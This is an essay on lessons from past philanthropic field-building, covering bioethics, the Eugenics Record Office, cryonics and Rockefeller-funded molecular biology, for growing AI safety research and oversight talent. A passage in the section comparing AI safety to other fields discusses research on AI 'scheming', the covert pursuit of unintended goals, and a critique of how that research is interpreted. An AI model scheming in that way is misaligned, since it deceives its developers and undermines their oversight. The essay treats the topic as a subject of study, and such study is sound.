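# Lessons from philanthropic field-building for growing AI safety research and oversight talent

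## What field-building is and how AI safety recruits today

Philanthropic field-building is the deliberate use of charitable money to create or enlarge an area of research or professional work. Foundations in the United States helped establish bioethics this way in the 1960s and 1970s, and helped expand geriatrics, the medicine of old age, from the early 1980s. A small group of donors is now trying to do the same for AI safety research, the technical and policy work meant to prevent serious harm from advanced AI systems. These donors also pay to train oversight talent, meaning people who can test, audit, regulate or advise on AI systems from outside the companies that build them.

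A field is a group of people who share problems, methods, training, places to publish and paid posts. A popular topic without jobs is not a field, and neither is a lone researcher with a good idea. In care for the dying, for example, a donor builds a field by paying young doctors to specialise in pain relief, helping hospitals create permanent posts for them and starting a journal where they can compare treatments. If the donor instead paid a hospital to nurse fifty dying patients, the care would end when the money did. A fellowship is a fixed-term paid place for training or research that goes to a person rather than a project, such as a year on a pain ward for one of these doctors at the donor's expense. If the doctor spends the year inside a health ministry, with the donor still paying the salary, the fellowship is called a placement.

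Suppose the donor leaves after twenty years. Lasting success means that the field still has its posts, its recruits and its purpose. Capture means that the field has come to serve a funder, an industry or a state that it ought to be able to criticise. For example, a drug company might take over the funding, and the specialists might stop criticising its painkillers. Drift means that the field has lost its purpose without any such party in control. The specialists might find steadier work treating sports injuries, until few of them see dying patients.

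Funders mostly use the same few tools. Workshops introduce people who have been working on the same problem in separate departments. Fellowships give people time and training while they are still choosing a career. Professorships provide permanent posts and, because professors teach, a stream of students. Centres bring researchers, visitors and a library together in one place. Journals give newcomers somewhere to publish and hiring committees a way to judge them. Placements teach fellows how a legislature or an agency works and give the host an expert it has no budget for.

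### Muehlhauser's review of earlier fields

By 2016 the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, had taken up risks from advanced AI as a cause and wanted to know how young fields grow. *Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth* (2017), by staff member Luke Muehlhauser, was one result. He collected candidate cases from existing histories of philanthropy, from colleagues and from his own knowledge. He chose among them mostly by how closely they resembled AI risk research as of mid-2016 and whether helpful sources on them existed. For the project, he read or skimmed more than fifty book-length histories.

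Muehlhauser found that funders have already tried most of the obvious methods, and that these often work. He estimates that early funders of bioethics spent $10 million to $20 million from the late 1960s through the 1970s. Some of this went to the Hastings Center, which hired researchers, ran workshops, brought in visiting scholars and started what soon became the field's leading journal. Some created the Kennedy Institute of Ethics, which grew to 20 full-time scholars and 55 graduate students within three years. Muehlhauser thinks these funders did the obvious things and "got lucky" in how far the effects reached. The John A. Hartford Foundation's campaign for geriatrics seemed more typical to him. By 2012 the foundation had made 560 grants worth $451 million for centres, doctoral and postdoctoral researchers, curricula and practitioner training. Many of these worked well and some disappointed,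 and he found it hard to say how efficiently the foundation had spent the money.

His other general finding is that fields differ enormously in who paid, in whether the funders waited for proposals or pursued their own plan, and in how much of the growth came from events outside anyone's plan. American environmentalism grew mainly on the support of many small donors. Between 1965 and 1970, the share of Americans who told Gallup that air and water pollution should get more government attention rose from 17% to 53%, and no foundation's strategy explains a shift of that size. The major environmental organisations played almost no part in the National Environmental Policy Act of 1969, which later became one of their main legal tools.

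Neoliberalism, the movement to revive free-market economics, had a fairly small number of rich backers who supported its scholars for decades. When the stagflation of the 1970s discredited the prevailing economics, those scholars had an alternative ready. Muehlhauser warns that the same plan may work less well for ideas without rich beneficiaries, because neoliberal policies favoured big business and wealthy individuals, who could afford to spread the ideas.

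This variety limits what we can conclude from the first finding. If workshops, fellowships and centres appear in case after case, they cannot by themselves explain why bioethics transformed its subject within a couple of decades while other fields developed slowly.

Muehlhauser's review is also fairly thorough only on bioethics, and he says that his impressions of the other fields are more likely to be mistaken. He wanted to spend under ten hours on the conservative legal movement and relied mainly on one book. His main source on the Hartford Foundation's grants was a single conversation. He favored cases that resemble AI risk, which makes sense for a funder looking for things to try, but they cannot be used to estimate a success rate because they are not a fair sample of all the fields that foundations have tried to start.

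### Why famous successes mislead

Failed fields leave few histories because they have no professional society to commission one and nobody asks their founders for memoirs. Suppose that foundations paid for workshops and fellowships in a hundred would-be fields and that ten of them flourished. A historian who studied only those ten might credit the workshops and fellowships with the success, although the ninety failures had them too. Muehlhauser's preference for cases with good sources biases his sample toward successes. The wider historical research at Coefficient Giving is more biased still, since the organisation commissioned historians to analyse "major philanthropic success stories", such as the campaign for marriage equality in the United States.

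Muehlhauser did include two fields that hardly grew. Cryonics is the freezing of people whom medicine can no longer sustain, in the hope of reviving them later, and molecular nanotechnology is a proposed way of building objects atom by atom. Advocates of both courted the public before they had done much technical work and disparaged scientists in neighbouring fields, who then shut them out. He is very unsure that this held the two fields back, because the doubtful feasibility of their ideas might fully explain why they hardly grew. He also reports that two popular books, *Silent Spring* and *Animal Liberation*, helped environmentalism and animal advocacy grow. Those were public movements more than research fields, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that early publicity does not always prevent a field from growing.

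Growing fields also attract funders. In *Ideas in Philanthropic Field Building*, a guide for foundation staff, Hirschhorn and Gilmore (2004) recommend looking for practices to which people already give their own time and money, and avoiding ideas in decline. One example is the Robert Wood Johnson Foundation's programme to promote palliative care in hospitals. By then, health professionals were rebelling against managed-care companies' treatment rules, and news reports of assisted suicides had drawn public attention to how people die.

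Muehlhauser's cases show the same order of events. Geriatrics had its own journals, textbooks and professional societies before the Hartford Foundation made it a priority. The John M. Olin Foundation became the largest funder of law and economics, the economic analysis of legal rules, after learning of the subject from Henry Manne, who had already organised seminars and a centre for it. The later money may still have done a great deal, and Muehlhauser has little doubt that American geriatrics would have grown much more slowly without Hartford. But a programme's effect should be judged against what would have happened to the field without it. If the field was already growing, comparing it with its size when the funder arrived gives the funder too much credit.

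Evidence about AI safety field-building has a similar weakness. Coefficient surveyed several hundred people in the field, and over 60% named a specific field-building project among the most important factors in their choice of path, according to *AI safety fieldbuilding*, a guide from the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours. But a survey of people in the field leaves out everyone who took the same courses and then went to work on something else.

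### The money, programmes and people of AI safety in late 2026

Spending on AI safety has risen steeply. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a list that the grant platform Manifund keeps for applicants and donors, gives these figures as of 1 November 2026.

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409 million | $1 billion |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250 million |
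| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $200 million |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million |
| Astralis Foundation | no figure | $100 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $64 million |
| Lightcone Commons | $0 | $45 million |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | about $15 million | $40 million |
| Five smaller funders together | about $17 million | about $53 million |

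The rows add up to roughly $566 million for 2025 and $1.85 billion for 2026. Both totals count some money twice, for instance when Coefficient pays an organisation that makes its own grants. Several of the 2026 entries are also uncertain. The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, had published no list of its grants in this area by November, and Manifund estimated its figure. Longview's $200 million was a target in hiring materials that it has since taken down. Even so, these flaws are far too small to account for a tripling within a year. Coefficient accounts for more than half of the 2026 total, so the field depends on very few donors, as neoliberalism did. The field is closer to environmentalism in that stricter oversight could cost large companies money.

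Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports the same rise in its commitments to technical AI safety, security and field-building, from $168 million in 2024 to $351 million in 2025, with over $1 billion expected for 2026. Coefficient committed $352 million in August 2026 alone. These sums are larger than a year's spending on training people because some grants run for several years and much of the money funds research directly. More than $70 million for the laboratory Redwood Research covers two years, and $68 million for the research group Epoch AI covers three. Coefficient's largest AI safety grant so far, $160 million for the new organisation Resolution, funds alignment research.

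AI safety recruits and trains people through a few types of programme. BlueDot Impact runs introductory courses, and Kairos supports the organisers of university student groups. Research fellowships include SPAR and MATS, which matches newcomers with mentors. GovAI and the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) offer fellowships for people heading into policy, Horizon places fellows in government, and Tarbell trains journalists. New programmes keep appearing. In early November, cleverhack's *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (2026) added a residency at Anthropic for established technical leaders, the M3 fellowship for senior security professionals, and a course in Washington for technical people moving into policy.

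Most of the training is for research. 80,000 Hours reports that Kairos and Constellation, another field-building organisation, estimate that programmes will train around 2,000 research fellows in 2026 and only around 300 fellows for other kinds of work. That many trainees would be about twice the field's full-time workforce in 2025.

*AI safety field growth analysis 2025* (2025), the newest full count of those workers, estimates that there are about 1,100 full-time equivalents, 600 in technical work and 500 in non-technical work. The same author counted 400 in 2022, and 80,000 Hours estimates that there were a few dozen in 2017. The 2025 figure is probably too low, because the author worked from a list of organisations and later acknowledged missing some that a reader named. It is also going out of date quickly. BlueDot has taught over 7,000 people, and almost 1,000 of them work full-time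 in AI safety today. In a field of 1,100, that would make about nine in ten workers BlueDot alumni, which is hard to believe. Either the field has grown a good deal since the count or the two figures use different definitions of an AI safety job.

Frontier AI companies, which train the most capable models and include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, also have few safety staff. In *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, Olson (2026) roughly estimated in March that the people focused on safety might fit on one transatlantic flight.

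Published research is a broader measure of the field and has grown faster. *Whose Safety?* (2026) examined machine-learning and ethics venues and counted 34 AI safety papers in 2020, or 0.5% of all accepted papers, and 1,282 in 2025, or 6.4%. Many people who write such papers probably also do other research and would not appear in a count of full-time safety workers.

It is uncertain how much of this growth the funders caused. 80,000 Hours credits part of it to the surge of interest that followed advanced language models, but holds that the field would have grown far less without active field-building. The number of papers rose from 160 in 2023 to 580 in 2024, before Coefficient Giving doubled its commitments in 2025, but Coefficient had already been funding the area for years, so the timing does not show how much its funding contributed. Coefficient's first reason for now spending so much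 more is the speed of AI progress, and its second is a wave of new donors that it expects. It also reports that there are more promising projects than people to work on them.

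## Deciding whether a field is ready to be built

Even when a field has more promising projects than people, a funder should find out whether its central claims hold up when outsiders test them before paying to train anyone. Trainees learn what their teachers believe, so if the teachers are wrong, training spreads their mistake. The Eugenics Record Office, for example, was good at training people and finding them jobs, but its science was false. The funder should also check whether the field has critics with enough standing that its leaders must answer them, and whether scientists in neighbouring fields will work with it.

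### The Eugenics Record Office, 1910 to 1939

Eugenics was a movement to improve human heredity by controlling who had children. One of its American leaders, the biologist Charles Davenport, ran a research station at Cold Spring Harbor, New York. He believed that single genes could explain complicated human traits, including "feeblemindedness", then a loose term for low intelligence. In 1910 he persuaded Mary Harriman, a railway magnate's widow, to pay for an office that would collect and study family histories. She gave more than $500,000 over eight years, according to an archive's note on the New York Times article *Harriman philanthropy to have a board of scientific directors*. John D. Rockefeller and others also gave money. In 1918 the office became part of the Carnegie Institution of Washington, a research body endowed by the steel magnate Andrew Carnegie. The closing accounts in *Notes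 on the history of the Eugenics Record Office* put the total cost over 29 years at a little over $1 million, including the building and an endowment.

The office trained 258 field workers between 1910 and 1924, according to *The Eugenics Record Office at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory (1910–1939)*, a short history. Most had degrees in biology, and many were women, who had few other careers open to them. Diwan (2022), in *Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory e o Eugenics Record Office (1890-1939)*, describes summer courses where nursing and social work students from New York learned to record a family's traits on standard forms. By 1924 the office had 750,000 completed cards.

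Many of the trainees went on to work as eugenics specialists in hospitals, asylums and other state institutions. Harry Laughlin, the superintendent, wanted the law to create more such posts and campaigned for certified "professional eugenicists" with their own assistants. *At a Glance*, a study of eugenicists' family charts, recounts that he also thought a family study of the kind his office produced should be compulsory in every sterilisation case. A funder who judged the programme by the number of people it trained and placed would have considered it a success.

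The data that these people collected were close to worthless. *Eugenics and Modern Biology* (Allen, 2011) describes a field worker who studied a Pennsylvania family called the Dacks. She described one member as a silly old fellow who drank and stole sheep, although he had died almost fifty years earlier and she was relying only on the memories of old neighbours. The analysis was no better. If two apparently normal parents had a "feebleminded" child, researchers assumed that both carried a hidden gene for the condition, then searched the family's past for ancestors who might fit the label. Davenport used such methods to conclude that love of the sea was hereditary in the families of naval officers. He also published family trees for pellagra, a vitamin deficiency.

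Laughlin took these findings to legislators. As expert adviser to the House immigration committee, he presented a survey of prisons that seemed to show a hereditary tendency to crime among southern and eastern Europeans. Joseph Gilman, a professor of business administration, pointed out in 1924 that Laughlin had compared prisoners in 1921 with the population in 1910, before many of the immigrants had arrived. Laughlin also had not adjusted for age and sex, although prisoners are mostly young men and immigrants were more often male. Congress passed a severe immigration law that year. Diwan considers Laughlin's part in it decisive, though fear of immigration was widespread outside his office.

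Laughlin's influence on sterilisation is easier to trace. He wrote a model law, and in *Buck v. Bell* (1927) the Supreme Court upheld Virginia's version by eight votes to one. Diwan reports that about thirty states adopted compulsory sterilisation laws, which affected some 70,000 people up to the 1970s. Germany's 1933 sterilisation law also drew on his model.

#### The critics and the review

Good criticism of eugenics was available almost from the start. In 1913 David Heron of the Galton Laboratory in London attacked the American work on feeblemindedness as biased, careless and self-contradictory. Heron was a committed eugenicist who feared that poor work would discredit the cause. In 1916 the anthropologist Franz Boas complained that eugenicists assumed traits were inherited instead of proving it. In the 1920s two leading geneticists, Thomas Hunt Morgan and Herbert Spencer Jennings, added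 their objections. Morgan argued that nobody could claim a single gene caused feeblemindedness until someone had defined where feeblemindedness began and ended.

Historians disagree about how many scientists shared these doubts. Haney (2024), in *Model Heredity*, dates the turn against eugenics to around 1920 and argues that many of the laws came after scientists had begun to reject the theory behind them. According to the short history of the office, which cites the historian Diane Paul, Morgan and Jennings were exceptions, and most scientists respected the office until the late 1930s. If Paul is right, a funder who polled scientists in 1925 would have heard mostly approval. The funder would have learned far more by reading Heron and Morgan, because their objections were specific and anyone could have checked them.

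Harriman's office had a scientific board, chaired by Alexander Graham Bell, whose members included the pathologist William Welch and the economist Irving Fisher. Bell already believed in eugenics and had set up a committee on it at Davenport's suggestion. Davenport was the board's secretary and was authorized to raise money in its name. The members were eminent, but there is no sign that any of them was appointed to question the work.

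The Carnegie Institution did not appoint an outside committee until 1929, eleven years after it took over the office and sixteen years after Heron's attack. The committee criticised the office's reliance on subjective descriptions and disliked Laughlin's political work, but he carried on. A report in the Carnegie Institution of Washington's own series (1934) still credited the office with leading the way to modern human genetics. A second review followed in 1935. (Allen dates it to 1937, but a surviving letter from one of the reviewers supports Diwan's date of 1935.) This time the committee found that the records were unsuitable for genetic research and that the office was spending heavily on "a futile system for indexing" them. It advised the office to stop all campaigning on sterilisation and immigration.

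One reviewer, the geneticist L. C. Dunn, was kinder in a July 1935 letter to the Carnegie Institution's president. He called the archives pioneering because nobody else had been collecting family histories when the work began. He added that university laboratories could probably do research on human heredity just as well.

Even then, the office took more than four years to close. Laughlin kept working until late 1938. Vannevar Bush, the Carnegie Institution's new president, cut the office's budget by 80%. The office closed on 31 December 1939, but the sterilisation laws remained in force for decades.

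### Bioethics and the gap that doctors left

Bioethics also reached hospitals, medical schools and government within a couple of decades. Its central claims are about right and wrong, so experiments could not have tested them before the foundations began funding the field. The field was ready because people in authority needed answers and the profession that should have provided them had declined to.

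Muehlhauser takes this explanation mainly from the historian Robert Baker. From 1903 until the 1970s, the American Medical Association left doctors to interpret its ethical principles themselves. Then heart transplants and scandals such as the Tuskegee study, in which government researchers left Black men with syphilis untreated, led legislators and judges to seek guidance. When organised medicine would not give it, they turned to a mixed group of theologians, philosophers and lawyers who had begun to study these ethical questions full time.

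Baker supports his case with a comparison to Europe, where doctors faced the same new technologies but their professional bodies had kept control of medical ethics. The Royal Dutch Medical Association negotiated the rules on euthanasia directly with the legal authorities, and would-be bioethicists remained second-tier figures. The comparison is better evidence than most histories of a field offer, because it includes places where the field did not take off. The cause is still somewhat uncertain, because the early foundations were American too.

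The foundations' money mattered because it paid for work that was ready when the demand came. The Rockefeller Foundation and other donors supported the Hastings Center, which opened in 1969, and the Kennedy Foundation created the Kennedy Institute two years later. Early members of the Kennedy Institute wrote both the *Belmont Report*, a government statement of principles for research on human subjects, and the textbook *Principles of Biomedical Ethics*. In 1972, none of the 94 American medical schools that answered a survey about ethics teaching required a course. By 1984, 84% of schools did. Doctors had written no textbooks on ethics because the subject had not been required, so teachers used the bioethicists' book, and a generation of doctors learned to think in its terms.

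Hospitals changed even faster. A survey published in 1983 found ethics committees in only 4.3% of larger hospitals. A presidential commission then recommended them and published a model law, and two years later the figure was 60%. No foundation could have bought that increase, but the early grants had ensured that the committees had people to consult and material to read.

A gap like this is a good sign that a field will grow, but it is not evidence that the field's ideas are right. Eugenics also filled a gap, since asylums wanted experts on heredity and, as Dunn noted, hospitals were not yet keeping family histories. A sceptical funder might reply that the reassuring facts about bioethics are visible only in hindsight. Doctors and scientists argued with the early bioethicists in public hearings, and the field later took in many people who rejected its founders' views. The founders tended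 to put duties and religious principles first, while many bioethicists today are openly utilitarian. Davenport's eugenics office never made room for its opponents in that way.

### Cryonics and molecular nanotechnology

The advocates of cryonics and molecular nanotechnology had the opposite problem. Scientists already worked in neighbouring fields, but the advocates had turned them hostile by disparaging them and by seeking publicity before doing much technical work. According to Muehlhauser, cryobiologists and chemists resented the attention the newcomers were getting, and some wrongly suspected that it was bringing in a lot of money.

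In cryonics the quarrel became bitter. Cryobiologists called cryonicists frauds until the cryonicists threatened to sue. The cryobiologists also changed the bylaws of their professional societies to keep cryonicists out, threatened to boycott the only supplier of suitable storage vessels, and urged California's funeral regulators to investigate. Most of these details come from a cryonicist, Mike Darwin, and cryobiologists might remember the events differently. In nanotechnology the cost was more clearly financial. When the US government set up its National Nanotechnology Initiative, it favoured more feasible work in chemistry and materials science and largely left out Eric Drexler, who had founded the field.

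Perhaps none of this mattered much. Nobody has revived a frozen person or built the molecular assemblers Drexler proposed. If the ideas were unworkable, courtesy would not have made them succeed, and the scientists who kept their distance were right to do so.

Two other cases help a little in choosing between these explanations. Eugenics also had a weak core, yet it flourished for decades with the approval of respected scientists, so weak claims alone do not stop a field from growing. Contempt does not always lead to exclusion either. Early scholars of law and economics would spend six weeks on family law and then announce that everyone in the subject was completely wrong. A former dean of the University of Chicago Law School recalled the standard reply: "No, we were only 80 percent wrong." But these scholars published their arguments in law reviews, where lawyers could answer them. The lack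 of early technical work probably damaged cryonics and nanotechnology more than rudeness did, because it left researchers in neighbouring fields little to argue with.

### How AI safety compares

The first difficulty with AI safety is defining its core. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, propose that the field should include any research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI. Many researchers would agree if asked, but in practice, they argue, people in the field often reserve the name for catastrophic risks from future systems and treat work on bias, privacy or misinformation as marginal. Policymakers also define safety differently, so an AI model could meet one definition and fail another. Wang (2024), in *Contesting AI Safety*, contrasts a 2022 White House blueprint, which counted discrimination as a safety problem, with SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that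 concentrated on mass casualties and severe financial damage.

A funder can reasonably choose to pay only for work on catastrophic risks, but it is dangerous to let that choice decide whose criticism counts. Harding and Kirk-Giannini point out that a field's boundaries determine what its members read, whom they work with and whom the public regards as an expert. If researchers on bias and privacy are excluded from the field, some of the people best placed to spot mistakes won't review the work.

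In 2024, Ahmed and colleagues described how the narrower community forms its beliefs. People came in through online forums and career advice, often by way of effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited resources. Forecasts of AI progress, research papers and prize competitions then reinforced the ideas that had attracted them, and members took those ideas into companies, universities and policy organisations. This is a persuasive history of the field's first two decades, but it cannot show whether the beliefs are true, because most fields recruit people who already care about the subject and then strengthen that concern.

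#### The comparison with ape language

A 2025 paper more directly challenged research on AI "scheming", the covert pursuit of goals that a system's developers did not intend. The researchers compared this work with attempts fifty years earlier to teach language to apes, in which confirmation bias and insularity led serious scientists astray. They warned that people who worry about rogue AI may be too quick to see it in a model's behaviour. They also noted that a small set of overlapping authors had written most of the scheming papers, according to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, which quotes the researchers at length.

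Like Heron, these critics take the risk seriously and want better evidence for it, so people in the field cannot dismiss them as hostile. Their complaint about interpretation resembles Morgan's. A claim that a model "schemes" is only as good as the definition of scheming, and two researchers with different expectations might read the same transcript differently.

AI safety has one large advantage over eugenics here because its researchers can run experiments that would settle their disputes. Morgan complained that students of human heredity had no such option. AI researchers can repeat a test on the same model with a changed prompt, remove the hint that might have produced the suspicious behaviour, and have the results within days. Further experiments could therefore answer the critics' objections to the papers of 2025. This advantage is smaller when outsiders cannot get access to a model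 or when companies control what their staff publish. It also does not extend to the field's largest claim, that future systems could cause a catastrophe, which nobody can fully test beforehand.

#### The charge of insularity

Transformer, whose main funder is Coefficient Giving, describes a community in which funders, researchers and company staff often know one another socially and work in a few buildings in London and the San Francisco Bay Area. For example, the founder and several researchers at METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced models, had come from frontier AI companies, and others had come from the organisations that fund and recruit for the field. Many researchers published first on LessWrong, an online forum, rather than at conferences. When David Krueger, a professor at the University of Montreal, asked people outside academia why they avoided the usual venues, one answer was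 "All the people I want to talk to are already working with me."

This has caused problems in at least one area, mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out what happens inside a model when it produces an answer. Researchers in natural language processing, the older study of how computers handle language, have complained that newcomers to interpretability ignore their conferences and reinvent their methods. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, called the surge of interest "misguided" and blamed it on the tastes of Anthropic's leaders and of grantmakers.

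The researchers give several replies, most often that they need to publish quickly. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, said that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which he compared to three years elsewhere. Peer review in computer science is also in poor shape, with overworked reviewers handing papers to chatbots, and researchers across machine learning now post their work online before anyone has reviewed it. These are good reasons to publish quickly but weaker reasons to show the work mainly to friends, since an outside critic can read a draft in an afternoon.

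Another reply is that academia rejected the subject first. Until quite recently, Krueger said, most academics regarded AI alignment, the attempt to make AI systems act according to human values, as "very fringe". Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher at Harvard, compared their suspicion to what people feel towards someone "trying to recruit you to their religion". This rejection gave the AI safety community some reason to build its own institutions.

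Saphra now calls safety a very hot topic in computer science departments, and applications to MATS grew about twentyfold in three years. Some academics in natural language processing have moved into mechanistic interpretability, partly because students wanted advisers and funders wanted researchers to fund. Cryobiologists never embraced cryonics like this, so AI safety seems to have much better relations with neighbouring fields. But popularity is limited evidence that a field is sound, since eugenics was also popular in universities and money attracts people to false ideas as easily as to true ones. Google DeepMind's 2025 announcement that it was pulling back from some of its interpretability work is more encouraging, because a field that can drop a fashionable line of research is less likely to spend decades on a mistaken one.

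### Checks before paying for training

A funder can start by asking the field's leaders for a few central claims that might turn out to be false, then paying someone outside the field to test them. In 1910, Harriman could have done this at little expense by sending two field workers separately to the same family and comparing their notes. For AI scheming, a funder could give the same transcripts to researchers inside and outside the field, without the original conclusions, and see whether they agree about what the model did. Moral or political claims, such as those in bioethics, can't be tested this way, and the best substitute is to check whether people who disagree with the founders can get jobs and publish.

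The reviewers should include someone who, like Heron, shares the field's aims but thinks its work is poor. The funder has to choose the reviewers, since a field's leaders will tend to pick their friends, and has to be willing to stop funding the field if the review is bad. The funder should also repeat the review before each large increase in funding. In 1910 the theory of the gene was new, and Davenport's ideas might have passed an honest review. By 1918, when the Carnegie Institution took over, Heron's criticism had been in print for five years, and a second review would have caught the problem before the immigration law and *Buck v. Bell*.

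If scientists in neighbouring fields avoid the new one, the funder should ask them why. They may have no interest in the problem, as American doctors had none in medical ethics, in which case the new field can do useful work without them. If they think the central idea is impossible, the funder needs to hear their reasons before spending more. If they mainly object to being ignored, the funder can fix that at little cost. For example, an AI safety programme could ask a specialist in natural language processing to comment on each interpretability project before it starts, to avoid repeating old work.

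Funders should require stronger evidence before paying people to advise governments than before paying them to do research, because laws are much harder to repeal than grants are to cancel. But governments are already writing laws on AI, and if funders wait, trained advisers may not be ready in time. Bioethicists had so much influence because they were ready when commissions and courts needed them. A sensible compromise is to train policy fellows early but teach them the best criticisms of the field along with its conclusions, so that they can tell legislators which claims are still in dispute.

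## Recruiting and training researchers

Newcomers learn research mainly by working beside someone who already does it well, so the supply of supervisors (senior researchers who can set a research agenda and train others) limits how fast a field can grow. In the 1930s the Rockefeller Foundation eased this limit by paying established physicists and chemists to work on biology, while younger scientists trained in laboratories like theirs. AI safety programmes, by contrast, have mostly started with younger people.

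### Warren Weaver and molecular biology, 1933 to 1951

In the 1920s the Rockefeller charities mostly gave universities buildings and endowments. Their officers feared that if they chose individual researchers, people would accuse them of dictating to science. Robert Kohler (1976) found in *The Management of Science* that one Rockefeller board spent $16 million on the natural sciences between 1923 and 1929, of which only 1.6% went directly to research. By then American universities had outgrown the Rockefeller Foundation's money, so the Foundation had to concentrate on fewer subjects to keep its influence.

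Warren Weaver, who chaired the mathematics department at the University of Wisconsin, had never done a biological experiment when he became the Rockefeller Foundation's director for natural sciences in 1932. That autumn he proposed a programme that covered the physics and chemistry of living things, genetics, psychology, and the earth and atmosphere, with smaller sums for subjects such as statistics. The Depression had reduced the Foundation's income, and partly for that reason its president, Max Mason, cut almost everything except the work on living things. This narrow focus later made the programme famous, and Kohler thinks the cuts helped Weaver by removing projects that would have distracted him.

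Weaver explained in the Rockefeller Foundation's *Annual Report 1958* why he had chosen biology. He wrote that physicists could already handle problems with two or three variables, such as how the pressure of a gas depends on its volume. They could also handle billions of variables, as long as the parts moved at random and averages were enough. Living things fell in between, because they had many parts that all affected one another. A watchmaker can take out a spring and study it alone, but a biologist learns much less from a heart outside the animal. Weaver believed that new instruments from physics and chemistry would let biologists study such systems molecule by molecule.

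Geneticists and embryologists were already calling for more chemistry in their subjects, and Kohler finds nothing new in Weaver's idea. But Weaver had roughly $2 million a year for all the natural sciences, and he did not belong to any biological discipline whose interests he might have favoured.

#### Finding people and moving them

Weaver taught himself enough biology to talk with researchers. According to the Philanthropy Roundtable, an association of donors, he and his staff then visited laboratories in the United States and Europe to find people with excellent technical skills and persuade them to work on living things. They already had contacts from the fellowships and grants of the 1920s. At first Weaver relied on outside committees to judge applicants, but as he gained confidence he increasingly sought out scientists and chose projects himself.

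He had hoped to give universities large sums to distribute, but the financial crisis of 1933 and 1934 prevented this, so he made project grants of about $6,700 a year, usually for three years. A typical grant brought physical scientists and biologists together to apply a new technique to a biological problem, while the university covered the overheads. By the end of 1934 he had chosen 39 projects. Sixteen were in biochemistry and biophysics, ten in physiology and embryology, seven in hormones and nutrition, and six in genetics.

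One of these grants went to the chemist Harold Urey and a group of biologists and biochemists at Columbia University for experiments with heavy water, which contains a heavier form of hydrogen. This form behaves much like ordinary hydrogen in the body, but instruments can tell the two apart, so researchers could give an animal labelled food or water and trace where the atoms went. The physicist Niels Bohr, the chemist George de Hevesy and the physiologist August Krogh received money for similar work with radioactive atoms in Copenhagen. In Uppsala, Theodor Svedberg was developing the ultracentrifuge, a machine that spins liquids fast enough to separate large molecules such as proteins. Rockefeller money also paid for several of the first ultracentrifuges in the United States, so a scientist who learned the method in one place was more likely to be able to use it in another.

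Fellowships brought younger people into this network. Weaver also planned small grants of $100 to $1,000 for former fellows in their first jobs, so they could keep doing research. The grants were hard to administer, and the financial crisis interrupted them.

Most recipients of project grants in biochemistry were chemists, physicists, physiologists or mathematicians rather than biochemists in the usual sense, and few of the older leaders of American biochemistry received one. By the late 1930s, Kohler writes, there was a new generation of biochemists who could use isotopes and the ultracentrifuge, and many of them came out of the Rockefeller programme. Weaver had brought in supervisors from other subjects rather than waiting for suitable biochemists to emerge.

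This worked in biochemistry because the subject already had departments, laboratories and posts, which biophysics lacked. Weaver reported in 1938 that able young physicists were interested in biophysics but hesitated to enter a profession that offered little chance of a permanent job. Building up the field would have required professorships, laboratories and years of recruitment, which the Foundation was unwilling to pay for.

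#### What the programme cost

The Foundation committed $88.3 million from 1932 to the start of 1959, of which $48.9 million was for experimental biology itself. These figures come from Weaver's published accounts and include later work on agriculture and viruses. The accounts contain no separate total for 1933 to 1951, when experimental biology was the division's main concern.

| Use of the $88.3 million | Share |
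|---|---|
| Research in universities and other laboratories | 62.5% |
| The Foundation's own field work in agriculture and viruses | 16.4% |
| Fellowships and other training | 13.5% |
| Endowments | 4.0% |
| Buildings | 3.6% |

The Foundation spent four to five times as much on research as on training. About 1,400 people held fellowships or scholarships in the natural sciences and agriculture over these years, at an average of roughly $8,500 each. Across all subjects, Tournès and Lin (2024), in *Rockefeller fellows as heralds of globalization*, count 13,633 people who held Rockefeller fellowships between 1914 and 1968.

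Weaver thought well-run fellowships were probably the best use of a foundation's money, but he also supported the people who trained the fellows. From the early 1950s, the Foundation gave some outstanding laboratory heads unrestricted grants for five or seven years. They could spend up to about 50% more than the annual average in any one year and keep whatever they saved for later. Weaver gave the example of a young researcher who had an offer from elsewhere. The laboratory head could use the reserve to promise next year's salary at once, even though the short-term grant that would eventually pay it might not arrive for months.

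#### Did fellows need a job to return to?

The International Education Board, a Rockefeller programme that awarded more than 500 science fellowships between 1923 and 1928, had an unofficial rule that candidates must have a guaranteed job in their home country (Siegmund-Schultze, 2015, *Rockefeller Philanthropy and Mathematical Emigration between World Wars*). Weaver's division inherited much of the Board's work, but it is unclear whether the division applied the rule to its own biology fellows.

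The rule made it more likely that a year abroad would benefit a whole department. The Foundation hoped that fellows would teach their colleagues at home what they had learned, according to Transatlantic Perspectives' *Rockefeller Foundation*, a short history of its work in Europe. The rule also meant that a fellow's employment had to be settled before the fellowship began. But it favoured people whom a university had already chosen. In 1925 the American mathematician George Birkhoff told the Board's president about promising young Europeans who could not get the positions they deserved at home, and a strict reading of the rule would have excluded them.

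Of the 130 mathematicians who held fellowships from the Board or the Foundation between 1924 and 1945, 33 later emigrated for good. Twenty-four of them went to the United States, nine as refugees from the Nazis. Siegmund-Schultze thinks the fellowship inspired or eased the move in many cases, since these mathematicians already knew people abroad. That was fortunate for the refugees, but a funder who wants to build up research in one country should expect to lose some of its best fellows.

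### How much did the Foundation cause?

The programme's results look impressive. Of 18 scientists who won Nobel Prizes for molecular biology between 1954 and 1965, 15 had received Rockefeller money. They received it, on average, more than nineteen years before the prize. The Foundation had also supported several of the groups whose work led to the discovery of DNA's structure, including John Randall's at King's College London and Linus Pauling's at the California Institute of Technology.

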